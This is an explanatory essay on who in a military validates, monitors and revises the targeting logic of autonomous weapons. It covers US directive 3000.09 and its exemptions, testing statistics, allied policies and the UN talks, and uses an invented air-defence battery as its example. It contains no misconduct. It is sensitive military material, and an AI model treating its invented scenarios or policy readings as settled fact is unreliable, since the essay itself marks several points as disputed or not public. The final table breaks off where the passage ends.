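# Human oversight of autonomous weapon targeting logic: who in a military validates, monitors and revises it

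## What is a weapon's engagement logic, and what would overseeing it involve?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Militaries have long used weapons with some of these abilities. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces the American ones back to the Mk-24 "Fido" in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper he wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Fido was an air-dropped torpedo that from May 1943 listened for German U-boats and homed in on them. The Patriot missile batteries and Aegis warships of the 1980s went further, with automatic modes for air raids too large for a crew to handle.

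A weapon's engagement logic is the set of rules, thresholds, learned models and settings by which it classifies, selects and attacks targets. The main American policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), uses nearly the same phrase, "target selection and engagement logic". Before the weapon is activated, people decide what a target looks like to the sensors, how closely an object must match, and where and for how long the weapon may search. The operator may never see the resulting logic, and its programmers may have worked on it years before the attack and far from where it takes place. A force that fields the weapon therefore has to decide who confirms that the logic is right, who watches for errors and who may change it.

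### An invented example

Suppose an air defence battery guards an airfield against cruise missiles. Its radar groups detections into tracks, each track being what the computer takes to be one moving object. In automatic mode the battery fires on any track that meets all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Setting | Harmless traffic that also meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Above 200 metres per second | An airliner at cruising height |
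| Heading | Within 10 degrees of the line to the airfield | A friendly jet coming home |
| Zone | Within 25 km and outside the civil air corridor | An airliner, if the corridor has moved and the battery's map has not |
| Identification | No valid reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query | Any aircraft with a broken transponder |

Together the conditions exclude most harmless traffic, but a friendly jet returning fast with a dead transponder meets all four. The battery will fire on it even though the battery is working as programmed. The Department of Defense calls this an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack.

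People can check or change this logic at several points. Before the battery enters service, an engineer can replay a month of recorded air traffic through it and count the friendly flights it would have shot at. An officer can adjust the speed and heading values, and redraw the zone when the airspace plan changes. A commander can also tighten the identification condition through a standing order that air defence forces call the weapons control status. Under "free", crews may fire on anything they have not identified as friendly; under "tight", only on what they have positively identified as hostile; under "hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. The battery's fourth condition is close to "free", so a commander who orders "tight" needs someone to change the software as well as someone to tell the crew. Adding a fifth condition, such as one on altitude, takes more work because it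 needs new code and new tests.

Real engagement logic can be just as simple. CAPTOR, a mine the US Navy fielded in 1979, sat anchored in deep water with a sonar that ignored surface ships and listened for submarines. When it detected a hostile one, it released a torpedo. According to Work, the risk of a mistaken attack was extremely low, partly because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The same logic would have been riskier in shallower or busier water. LOCAAS, an experimental loitering weapon, could fly out as far as 70 miles and then search an area of 62 square miles, or a larger one closer to its launch point, for anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried about unintended engagements as the search grew wider or longer.

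### Hand-written rules and learned models

The battery's four conditions are hand-written rules. Anyone with the file can read them, and after a bad shot an investigator can run the recorded track through them again to see why it passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, put Aegis and Patriot in this category in an April 2026 paper, because a given input produces a given output and engineers can trace why. The group acknowledges that these older systems have still produced tragic accidents. Being able to read the rules helps most with finding the error after an accident.

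The identification condition can instead be a learned model. Developers feed it thousands of labelled tracks of missiles and aircraft, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model then gives each new track a score between 0 and 1, and the battery treats anything above a threshold as a missile. A person can read the threshold, but even the developers may be unable to work out from the internal numbers why a particular track scored 0.93. That score also does not necessarily mean there is a 93 per cent chance that the track is a missile.

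People can measure error rates. Suppose that in tests on 1,000 missile tracks and 1,000 aircraft tracks, a system with a threshold of 0.90 misses 20 missiles and mistakes 10 aircraft for missiles, while with a threshold of 0.97 it misses 60 missiles and mistakes 2 aircraft. If 500 aircraft pass the airfield each day, the lower threshold produces about five false identifications daily and the higher one about one, before the other three conditions screen any of them out. An engineer can supply those figures, but choosing the threshold is a commander's decision because it means weighing the risk to the airfield against the risk to the aircraft.

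The figures hold only while the traffic resembles the test data. A model's accuracy can fall quickly and unpredictably outside its training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation give the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on the landscapes of Russia or Germany. It would still produce confident answers, with nothing to mark the wrong ones. The group is campaigning for legislation, but Work, who favours these weapons, also warned that AI is brittle in unexpected circumstances. He still expects learned models to reduce mistakes overall. He cites an analysis that attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan to misidentified targets, and humans made most of those misidentifications. Designers can also combine hand-written and learned logic, for instance by putting hand-written limits on zone and duration around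 a learned classifier, and whoever oversees the result has to understand both.

### Weapon categories and "the loop"

American policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of the kind of logic the weapon uses. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a particular flight of enemy aircraft is such a group, but a type of aircraft is not. The invented battery in automatic mode is therefore autonomous, because its crew has approved a description and the software finds the objects that fit it. It remains autonomous even if an officer sits beside it with a stop button, an arrangement the department calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. As Work explains it, a human chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, while an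 autonomous weapon chooses the target after a human activates it.

These definitions are disputed. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the current directive left key terms ambiguous. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the category should include the command software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones, because the decision to strike is moving into that software. If they are right, some engagement logic will run on servers far from any munition, and the people able to check it may also be far from the weapon. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but no replacement text appears to be public. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update.

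Public debate mostly uses different terms. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, a human "on the loop" can watch and stop attacks, and a human "out of the loop" does neither once the weapon is activated. These terms are convenient, but several writers want to drop them.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the directive never requires a human in the loop. He thinks the phrase suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not receive. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US warships since 1980. A commander authorises its use, and an operator switches it to automatic when too many threats arrive at once. Both exercise judgement, though neither approves each shot. Work makes a similar point with the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which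 finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds, so approving every attack would take 40 operators.

A human can also be in the loop and contribute very little. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the United Nations talks on these weapons, which said that an operator who presses the approval button by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) objects that autonomy belongs to particular functions and seldom to a whole system. The battery might track by itself but wait for permission to fire, and a single label would hide that difference. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that by the time a machine requests a person's approval for a strike, the chance to control it has largely gone.

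Work and Horowitz have both held senior posts under the policy they defend. Not everyone accepts "human judgement" as the replacement. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for "meaningful human control". The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, reports that 42 states also argued for it in a joint statement in September 2025. Horowitz reports that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase on the grounds that it implies an unrealistic degree of supervision.

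A plainer defect of the loop terms, when used to divide up the work of oversight, is that they describe only the operator at the time of the attack. They leave out whoever set the threshold earlier and whoever will change it later. Firlej and Taeihagh's distinction between direct and indirect control is more useful. Direct control concerns how far the system depends on a human, for example whether an operator can override it, while indirect control concerns how far people can trust its performance. Most of the work of indirect control happens away from the operator's console.

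### Where the logic enters the targeting cycle

American joint doctrine describes targeting as a cycle of six phases, with the attack in the fifth. The commander sets objectives and guidance; staff develop and prioritise targets; they match available weapons to those targets; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and staff assess the results, which inform the next cycle. For targets that appear at short notice, units in the fifth phase follow a quicker sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers often call such a sequence a kill chain.

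In automatic mode the battery runs nearly all of that quick sequence by itself, but people have shaped its behaviour throughout the longer cycle. (Air defence has its own planning procedures, but the cycle's phases still show where the decisions fall.) The commander's guidance sets how much risk to friendly aircraft is tolerable. The staff who match weapons to tasks decide whether the battery suits the airspace. Mission planners draw the zone, and the firing records go to the people who assess results. Several staffs therefore handle the engagement logic, and any of them may assume that another has checked it.

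### What doctrine can assign

Four kinds of instruction apply to the battery's crew. The law of war prohibits attacking a civilian airliner, even under orders. Policy, such as the 2023 directive, sets out which approvals the battery needed before it entered service. Rules of engagement are orders on when and how a force may use weapons, and they might tell the crew whether to fire on unidentified aircraft this week. Doctrine is a force's authoritative guidance on how it fights and who does what.

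The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) describes doctrine as fundamental principles with supporting tactics, techniques, procedures and terms, and says it is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". The U.S. Air Force has called it "authoritative, but not directive". The Army usually turns to doctrine first to solve a problem, because doctrine is often the easiest and quickest thing to change. But a duty that exists only in doctrine leaves room for discretion, and it could lapse without anyone disobeying an order. The Army also puts equipment-specific matters in technical manuals and administration in regulations, and engagement logic involves all of these. A duty to oversee it would probably need a regulation or a standing order to back up the doctrine.

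Contributors to Breaking Defense (2026) want doctrine to define "the extent and type of human involvement" in autonomous systems. To do that in a way a unit could act on, doctrine would have to supply five things for each task:

- a named post, so that one identifiable person holds the duty on any given day;
- the authority to act on what that person finds, including against a superior's wishes where necessary;
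- training in this particular logic and its known weaknesses;
- a procedure with triggers and time limits;
- a record that someone else can examine later.

An instruction provides most of these if it requires the battery's fire control officer to compare the zone map with the current airspace plan every six hours, suspend automatic mode if they differ, and log the result. The instruction that "commanders will ensure appropriate human judgement" provides none of them.

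### Validation, anomaly detection and revision

The work to be assigned consists of three jobs, each based on something the American directive calls for: validation, a monitoring regime and the ability to reprogram a system quickly.

Validation means showing that the logic does what its users need, lawfully, in the conditions where they will use it. Verification means checking only that the software matches its specification. The battery that shoots down the jet with the dead transponder passes verification, since it did what the specification required, but fails validation. Most validation is done before use, over weeks or months, and needs test engineers, lawyers and people who know the airspace. The validator's essential power is to keep the battery out of service or confine it to places that resemble the tests.

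Anomaly detection means noticing, during use, that the logic or the data reaching it is departing from what the validators approved. An operator may have only seconds to react when the battery locks on to an aircraft that is plainly lowering its wheels to land. Other anomalies are visible only in the records, as when an analyst finds that friendly helicopters have scored a little higher every day for a fortnight. Detecting them requires knowing what normal behaviour looks like. Annett and Giordano want every anomaly to produce a signal that a human can recognise in time to respond. The signal is of little use unless the person who receives it has the authority to stop the firing at once, without asking permission.

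Revision is an authorised change to the rules, thresholds, data or models, including withdrawal of the whole system. More extensive changes take longer. A trained officer can redraw the zone in minutes, while retraining the identification model takes data, specialists and probably the manufacturer. Who can authorise a change should also depend on how extensive it is, because even a local fix can have effects that the person making it cannot see. For example, raising the threshold to protect the helicopters also lets more missiles through. A new setting is unvalidated until someone tests it, so a crew under attack may have to decide whether to use it or keep logic they know is faulty.

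## What do today's policies and doctrine require, and whom do they name?

American policy assigns validation, monitoring and revision mostly to senior officials and programme offices far from the weapon. The governing text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The original definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduced at the time, refers to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 edition drops the word "human", but this matters little because its glossary defines an operator as a person. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the reissue to a decade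 of change and to the department's rule that it renew directives at set intervals.

### What every weapon must meet

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through to use in combat. Its central requirement is that their design must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate". It does set out what testing, training and doctrine should together give the department confidence in:

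- the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is adapting to defeat it;
- it completes each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator before going on;
- it is robust enough to keep failures, and the harm they do, low.

The limits on time and area are the most concrete of these. If the invented battery's commander has authorised automatic fire within 25 km for two hours, the software must not continue firing after two hours or pursue a track beyond 25 km without new authorisation.

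The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the airfield's commander cannot decide from a general threshold whether to set the identification model at 0.90 or 0.97.

The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but it does not specify who these personnel are. A learned model with good development records might meet this requirement if the phrase means the manufacturer's engineers, but might fail if it includes the battery's fire control officer, who sees only a score.

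The directive excludes several kinds of system, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. It would not cover CAPTOR, the torpedo-firing mine, if the Navy fielded it today. On an ordinary reading, it also does not cover software that recommends targets to a staff but fires nothing.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that fits none of the exemptions needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A working group drawn from the policy, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff supports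 the reviewers.

At the first review, the officials have only a design to assess. They verify that it allows for human judgement, that it will keep the weapon within limits of time and area, and that the engagement logic and the plan for using the weapon together account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

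Before a weapon that goes through the review can be fielded, they need evidence that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that lawyers have finished their legal review. A monitoring regime must be in place to detect changes in the environment, the data inputs or the way people use the weapon. Testers must also have shown that someone can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

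Many weapons do not go through it. The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft by firing at materiel (equipment such as missiles, as opposed to people) in sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel;
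- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel.

The hypothetical battery is exempt because it fires at missiles, defends an airfield with people on it, and has a crew that can intervene. Its programme must still test it and obtain a legal review. The programme must also document why the exemption applies, under guidance that the under secretary for acquisition oversees. But the three senior officials never examine its four conditions. Patriot and Aegis do the same kind of defensive work, so the exemption would cover them too.

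In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly the officials apply these requirements. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to undergo the senior review. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with lethal force, or any that did had received a waiver. In September 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

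### Who holds which duty

The directive is quite specific about offices. The table gives the duties that bear most closely on engagement logic.

| Office | Duties |
|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Oversees the policy, receives requests for senior review, takes part in both reviews |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Oversees standards for developmental testing, develops certification for testers, takes part in the review before development |
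| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Takes part in the review before fielding, ensures that programmes must document exemptions |
| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | Oversees standards for realistic operational tests, sets standards for collecting data after fielding |
| Chief Digital and AI Officer | Issues guidance on testing AI, monitors and evaluates AI capabilities in weapons |
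| Under secretary for personnel and readiness | Sets training policy for individuals, units and staffs |
| General Counsel | Coordinates the legal side of senior reviews |
| Heads of the services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies | Design and test the weapon, write its doctrine and procedures, certify that operators have had training, arrange legal review and monitoring |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Writes joint doctrine and employment concepts |
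| Vice chairman | Takes part in both reviews |
| Combatant commanders | Use the weapon as its testing, training and approval allow, and prevent use or modification outside the exemptions without approval |

Combatant commanders are the four-star officers who run American operations in a region, or worldwide for a function such as transport. They are the lowest level of command to which the directive gives a duty by title. Below them, it refers to "commanders" and "operators", and to people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. All of them must act with "appropriate care".

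Suppose airspace planners move the civil corridor beside the airfield overnight, and the battery's map still shows the old one. Nobody has a stated duty to compare the map with the new plan. The service that owns the battery has arranged monitoring, but the directive describes it as a way to decide when the weapon needs more testing, which takes weeks. The combatant commander must keep the battery's use consistent with its testing, but may be on another continent. The crew must have clear procedures for switching functions off, but the directive does not say what should prompt them to do so.

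The combatant commander's duty to stay within the exemptions has a similar weakness. If a local headquarters sent the battery to guard a fuel dump with no people at it, the exemption might no longer apply, and the battery would need senior approval. To prevent that, someone on the staff has to know both where the battery is going and the terms on which it was exempted from review, but the directive does not say who.

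The department-wide directive requires the services and the chairman to write doctrine, procedures and training for these weapons, and the senior reviewers must confirm that these exist before the weapons are fielded. A directive at that level is arguably the wrong place to name a battery's duty officer, so the missing assignment should come from doctrine. Some units may already have made this assignment, but procedures for particular weapons are often not public.

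### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The directive is now due for replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The official list of directives, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still showed the edition of 25 January 2023 in mid-August, and no later edition appears to have become public by early December.

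Parts of the memorandum affect oversight regardless of what the new directive contains. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under that rule, a manufacturer could not send the battery a new identification model unannounced. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which nearly combines anomaly detection with revision. It also gave the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI.

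The memorandum is less clear about who answers for the targeting logic. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, it places accountability for AI use in the military chain of command. The memorandum does say that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable", but that sentence concerns civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance, and gives nobody a duty over how a weapon selects targets.

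### The dispute over definitions

The directive's definitions decide which weapons get a senior review, so whoever rewrites it will have to settle what it covers. Tan singles out the phrase "specific target group", which separates a chosen formation from a type of target, as unclear. For example, an operator might draw a box on a map around a tank company and tell a drone to attack the tanks inside it. If drawing the box amounts to selecting a formation, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. If the operator has only described a type of target and a place to look, the drone is autonomous and, when used offensively, needs approval twice.

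CSIS wants regulation, doctrine and training to treat targeting software as a weapon system. Some members of Congress also want to widen the rules. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, after lawmakers raised concerns about AI-generated target lists. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The extension would cover the staff officers who build target lists, whom the present directive barely covers.

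The directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz has pointed out, but one of the department's own officials told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that it "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop. An officer who relied on that description would wrongly expect someone to approve each shot the battery fires in automatic mode.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

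The directive governs weapons, while joint targeting doctrine governs the staff process that leads to an attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition of that doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it. Public knowledge of it comes from Bloomberg's 25 June report on internal documents and from outlets that relayed the report. Only the 2018 edition is public, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's website.

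*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) gives a fuller account of Bloomberg's findings. Under the current rules, a human operator initiates each action. The new text envisages systems in which AI could start certain steps of the process under human supervision. The technology is expected to speed up information handling and the preparation of operations, with decisions remaining under military command. Wondrasek quotes the text as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warning against over-reliance on AI output. He reports that it covers reducing civilian harm but offers no ethical guidelines for the "serious moral and legal dilemmas" it acknowledges.

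Amoussou describes the human-initiated process as the present rule and the AI-initiated one as a prospect with no date. Wondrasek's conclusion that the doctrine has already moved the human from initiating strikes to monitoring them goes further than this account supports. "Steps of the process" could also mean many actions short of an attack, such as sending a drone for a second look at a suspected missile launcher.

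According to Amoussou, the Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision resulted from several years of work and drew on lessons from various operations and on progress in AI. A defence official added that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military personnel keep control of every engagement. The official's first claim may well be accurate for planning software. The second is harder to reconcile with Phalanx and similar weapons, unless switching on the automatic mode counts as controlling each engagement that follows.

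If AI does begin initiating steps in the process, someone will have to oversee the logic that triggers them. In the launcher example, a threshold would determine which suspected launchers get the second look, and a human might never see a launcher that falls below it. The published accounts do not specify who on a targeting staff would monitor this logic, or whether that person could change the threshold.

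The Military Targeting Committee, another American body, might eventually take on part of the work. The Joint Staff, the services, the combatant commands and the intelligence agencies use it to coordinate targeting policy and standards. The Joint Staff reissued its instruction on the committee, CJCSI 5140.01D, in August 2026. The committee would be a reasonable place to agree a common standard for checking engagement logic, but it could not monitor a particular battery overnight.

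The other is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, proposed in October 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo that sets out the next steps. The command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already recommended a robotics and autonomous systems command whose duties would include developing doctrine. Such a command could become the proponent for autonomous weapons, meaning the organisation in charge of their doctrine, training and standards. That work is currently spread across the services and the Joint Staff.

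### Britain, NATO and Australia

American allies use different words for much the same idea. According to a comparison in The Cove, the different formulas rest on the same body of law. The United States calls for appropriate human judgement, while Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight". Oversight is arguably the more useful word here, since it can cover work done before and after an attack.

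JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is the Ministry of Defence's rulebook for putting its AI ethics principles into practice. It covers all AI, including software that is not part of a weapon, so the American argument over whether the rules cover a targeting network does not arise. It requires defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This makes an individual responsible, which the American directive does only at the level of under secretaries and commanders-in-chief. But the officer is responsible for a whole organisation's use of AI and would not normally be in the operations room when a classifier starts to drift.

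Britain will soon need someone responsible for targeting logic shared across its armed services. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a Digital Targeting Web by 2027, a network that would let a sensor on a ship or in space pass a target to an aircraft, a drone or a cyber unit. No single crew would then own the logic that matches targets to weapons, and a senior naval officer might answer for one part of it and an air force counterpart for another.

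NATO allies adopted six principles with the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the most relevant to oversight, calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. Its wording is very similar to that of the Pentagon's own AI principles. The NATO principles list the qualities an AI system should have but leave each government to decide which staff will secure them. In a multinational headquarters, an American officer could therefore be relying on a classifier that another ally validated, with no common rule on who may suspend it.

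Australia is at an earlier stage. Its Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets principles but no operational standard, according to The Cove, which published its own draft unit procedures to help fill that gap.

### The United Nations talks

International law does not settle the matter either. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The separate, American-led Political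 Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy is voluntary and has nearly 60 signatories by Wondrasek's count.

A treaty would bind states, and each state would still have to turn a phrase such as "human control" into duties for particular officers, as the Pentagon has had to do with "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### Do the existing rules suffice?

The official who spoke to NOTUS thinks they do, because responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool already rests with the human operator and the chain of command, and the software does not change that. The directive supports this position by requiring testing, legal review and operator training even for weapons that do not need senior review. A flexible standard also has practical merits. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles needs to exercise a different kind of judgement from a drone unit operating over a town,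 and a single fixed level of supervision would suit neither.

Critics doubt that the standard still works when software is faster and harder to read. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy in weapons, but worries that militaries propose to move learned models from the narrow conditions of air defence into cities and ground combat, where they behave less predictably. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports similar worries from a Washington hearing in September. Craig Douglas Albert, as summarised by Wondrasek, also argues that a directive about weapon systems misses errors that enter earlier in the kill chain.

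The two sides disagree partly because the official is describing who will answer for a bad strike, while the critics want to know who is supposed to prevent it. The chain of command is a reasonable answer to the first question. But a commander can be fully accountable for the battery even if nobody on the staff is assigned to check its map. The critics have the better case on prevention, at least as far as published rules go, although their complaint applies more to doctrine than to the directive.

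Congress has begun to side with the critics. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's review process into law. The article notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and the draft tries to make the phrase more specific. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, include a means of intervening or terminating, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record target selection data and logic. The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

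Those records would help an analyst find the slow drift in the helicopter scores, or an investigator trace the cause of a bad shot. The draft is more specific about testing than about daily supervision. It would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

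## Who can validate engagement logic before use, and how much can testing show?

The testing office that faces this cut oversees only one of the three checks that engagement logic should pass before use. The checks are verification that the logic meets its specification, validation that it suits the job and the place, and a legal review of whether the force may use the weapon at all. Different people do each check, using different evidence.

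### The three checks

| Check | Who does it in the United States | What it could settle about the invented battery |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The manufacturer's engineers and the programme office; the under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards | Whether it fires only when all four conditions hold |
| Validation | Each service's operational test agency, under standards from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | Whether a crew can defend an airfield with it and spare other aircraft |
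| Legal review | Lawyers in the service that buys it | Whether any rule of law forbids the use its designers had in mind |

Verification is harder for autonomous weapons because a crew no longer makes up for faulty software. A crew can ignore a track that jumps about the screen, for instance, but autonomous software has to cope with every such track, and engineers have to anticipate them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is meant to help testers with systems that remove the operator or greatly reduce the operator's role. A second guidebook from the same office, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), asks developmental testers to look beyond the specification and examine emergent behaviour (things the system does that nobody programmed), whether operators trust the system as much as it deserves, and how it fits the force's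 plans for using it.

Operational test agencies, which are separate from the offices that buy weapons, then test the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense sets the general policy for their work in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and adapts it to AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual's most useful rule is that testers must keep an independent set of data that the developers never see. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on a second, confusingly called the validation set, and share a third with the testers. The independent set must have no examples in common with these three, must represent real operations, and must include cases unlike the training data. If developers could see the independent set, they would tend to tune the model to pass it, perhaps without meaning to, and the score would show very little.

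The manual also tells testers to evaluate the model as installed in the weapon, since compressing it to fit a smaller computer can change how it behaves. The manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because test procedures for them are immature.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews of its weapons anyway. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, two American military lawyers, Cherry and Johnson, think the obligation arguably binds non-parties too. They say the review examines a weapon's primary purpose, or the range of circumstances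 for which its designers made it.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon must be capable of being used lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. If its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, using it is "tantamount to blind firing". On that view, an opaque learned model could fail legal review however well it scored in tests.

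Cherry and Johnson conclude that existing American reviews, testing and policy are enough to keep these weapons lawful. That may be true of the decision to field a weapon. But when a review covers a range of circumstances, a crew cannot learn from it whether the current conditions in their airspace fall within that range.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers send 300 harmless aircraft past the battery and it fires at none of them. It could still have a low error rate rather than a zero one, because a battery that makes rare mistakes will often get through 300 trials without one. If it wrongly fires on a proportion *p* of harmless aircraft, its chance of firing at none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on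 the error rate of about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1 per cent.

At an airfield that 500 aircraft pass each day, a battery that wrongly attacked 1 per cent of them would make five such attacks a day. No commander would switch on that battery, but the 300 clean trials cannot rule out a rate that high.

Replaying a month of recorded traffic, about 15,000 tracks, does better. If the replay produces no wrongful attacks, the error rate is below roughly 1 in 5,000 tracks, which still allows up to about three wrongful attacks a month. By the same arithmetic, to show that the battery would make fewer than one such error a year, testers would need to replay about three years of traffic without one.

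The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, that the logic does not change during testing and that someone recognises every error. Airline schedules make independence doubtful. If the same 500 flights pass every day on the same routes, 15,000 tracks may contain little more information than 500. The bound would then be closer to 0.6 per cent, or three wrongful attacks a day. If engineers adjust a threshold after the 200th trial, the count has to start again.

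Combat further limits what testing can show. An enemy who finds a jamming pattern that confuses the battery will use it again, so errors will come in clusters. The ICRC also points to hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. More peacetime trials would give a more precise estimate of the peacetime error rate, but not of the rate in combat.

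### When half the identifications are wrong

Error rates also mean different things in different places. Take a classifier that recognises 99 per cent of lawful targets (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 98 per cent of everything else (its specificity). Suppose that 1 object in 50 in the area is a lawful target. Among 5,000 objects:

- 100 are lawful targets, and the classifier labels 99 of them "target";
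- 4,900 are not, and it labels 2 per cent of them, or 98, "target" as well.

It has applied the label 197 times, and 98 of those labels are wrong, which is almost exactly half. The classifier is performing to its specification. There are simply 49 other objects for every target, so a small error rate among them produces about as many false labels as true ones. The result changes greatly with the share of targets:

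| Lawful targets among the objects | Share of "target" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
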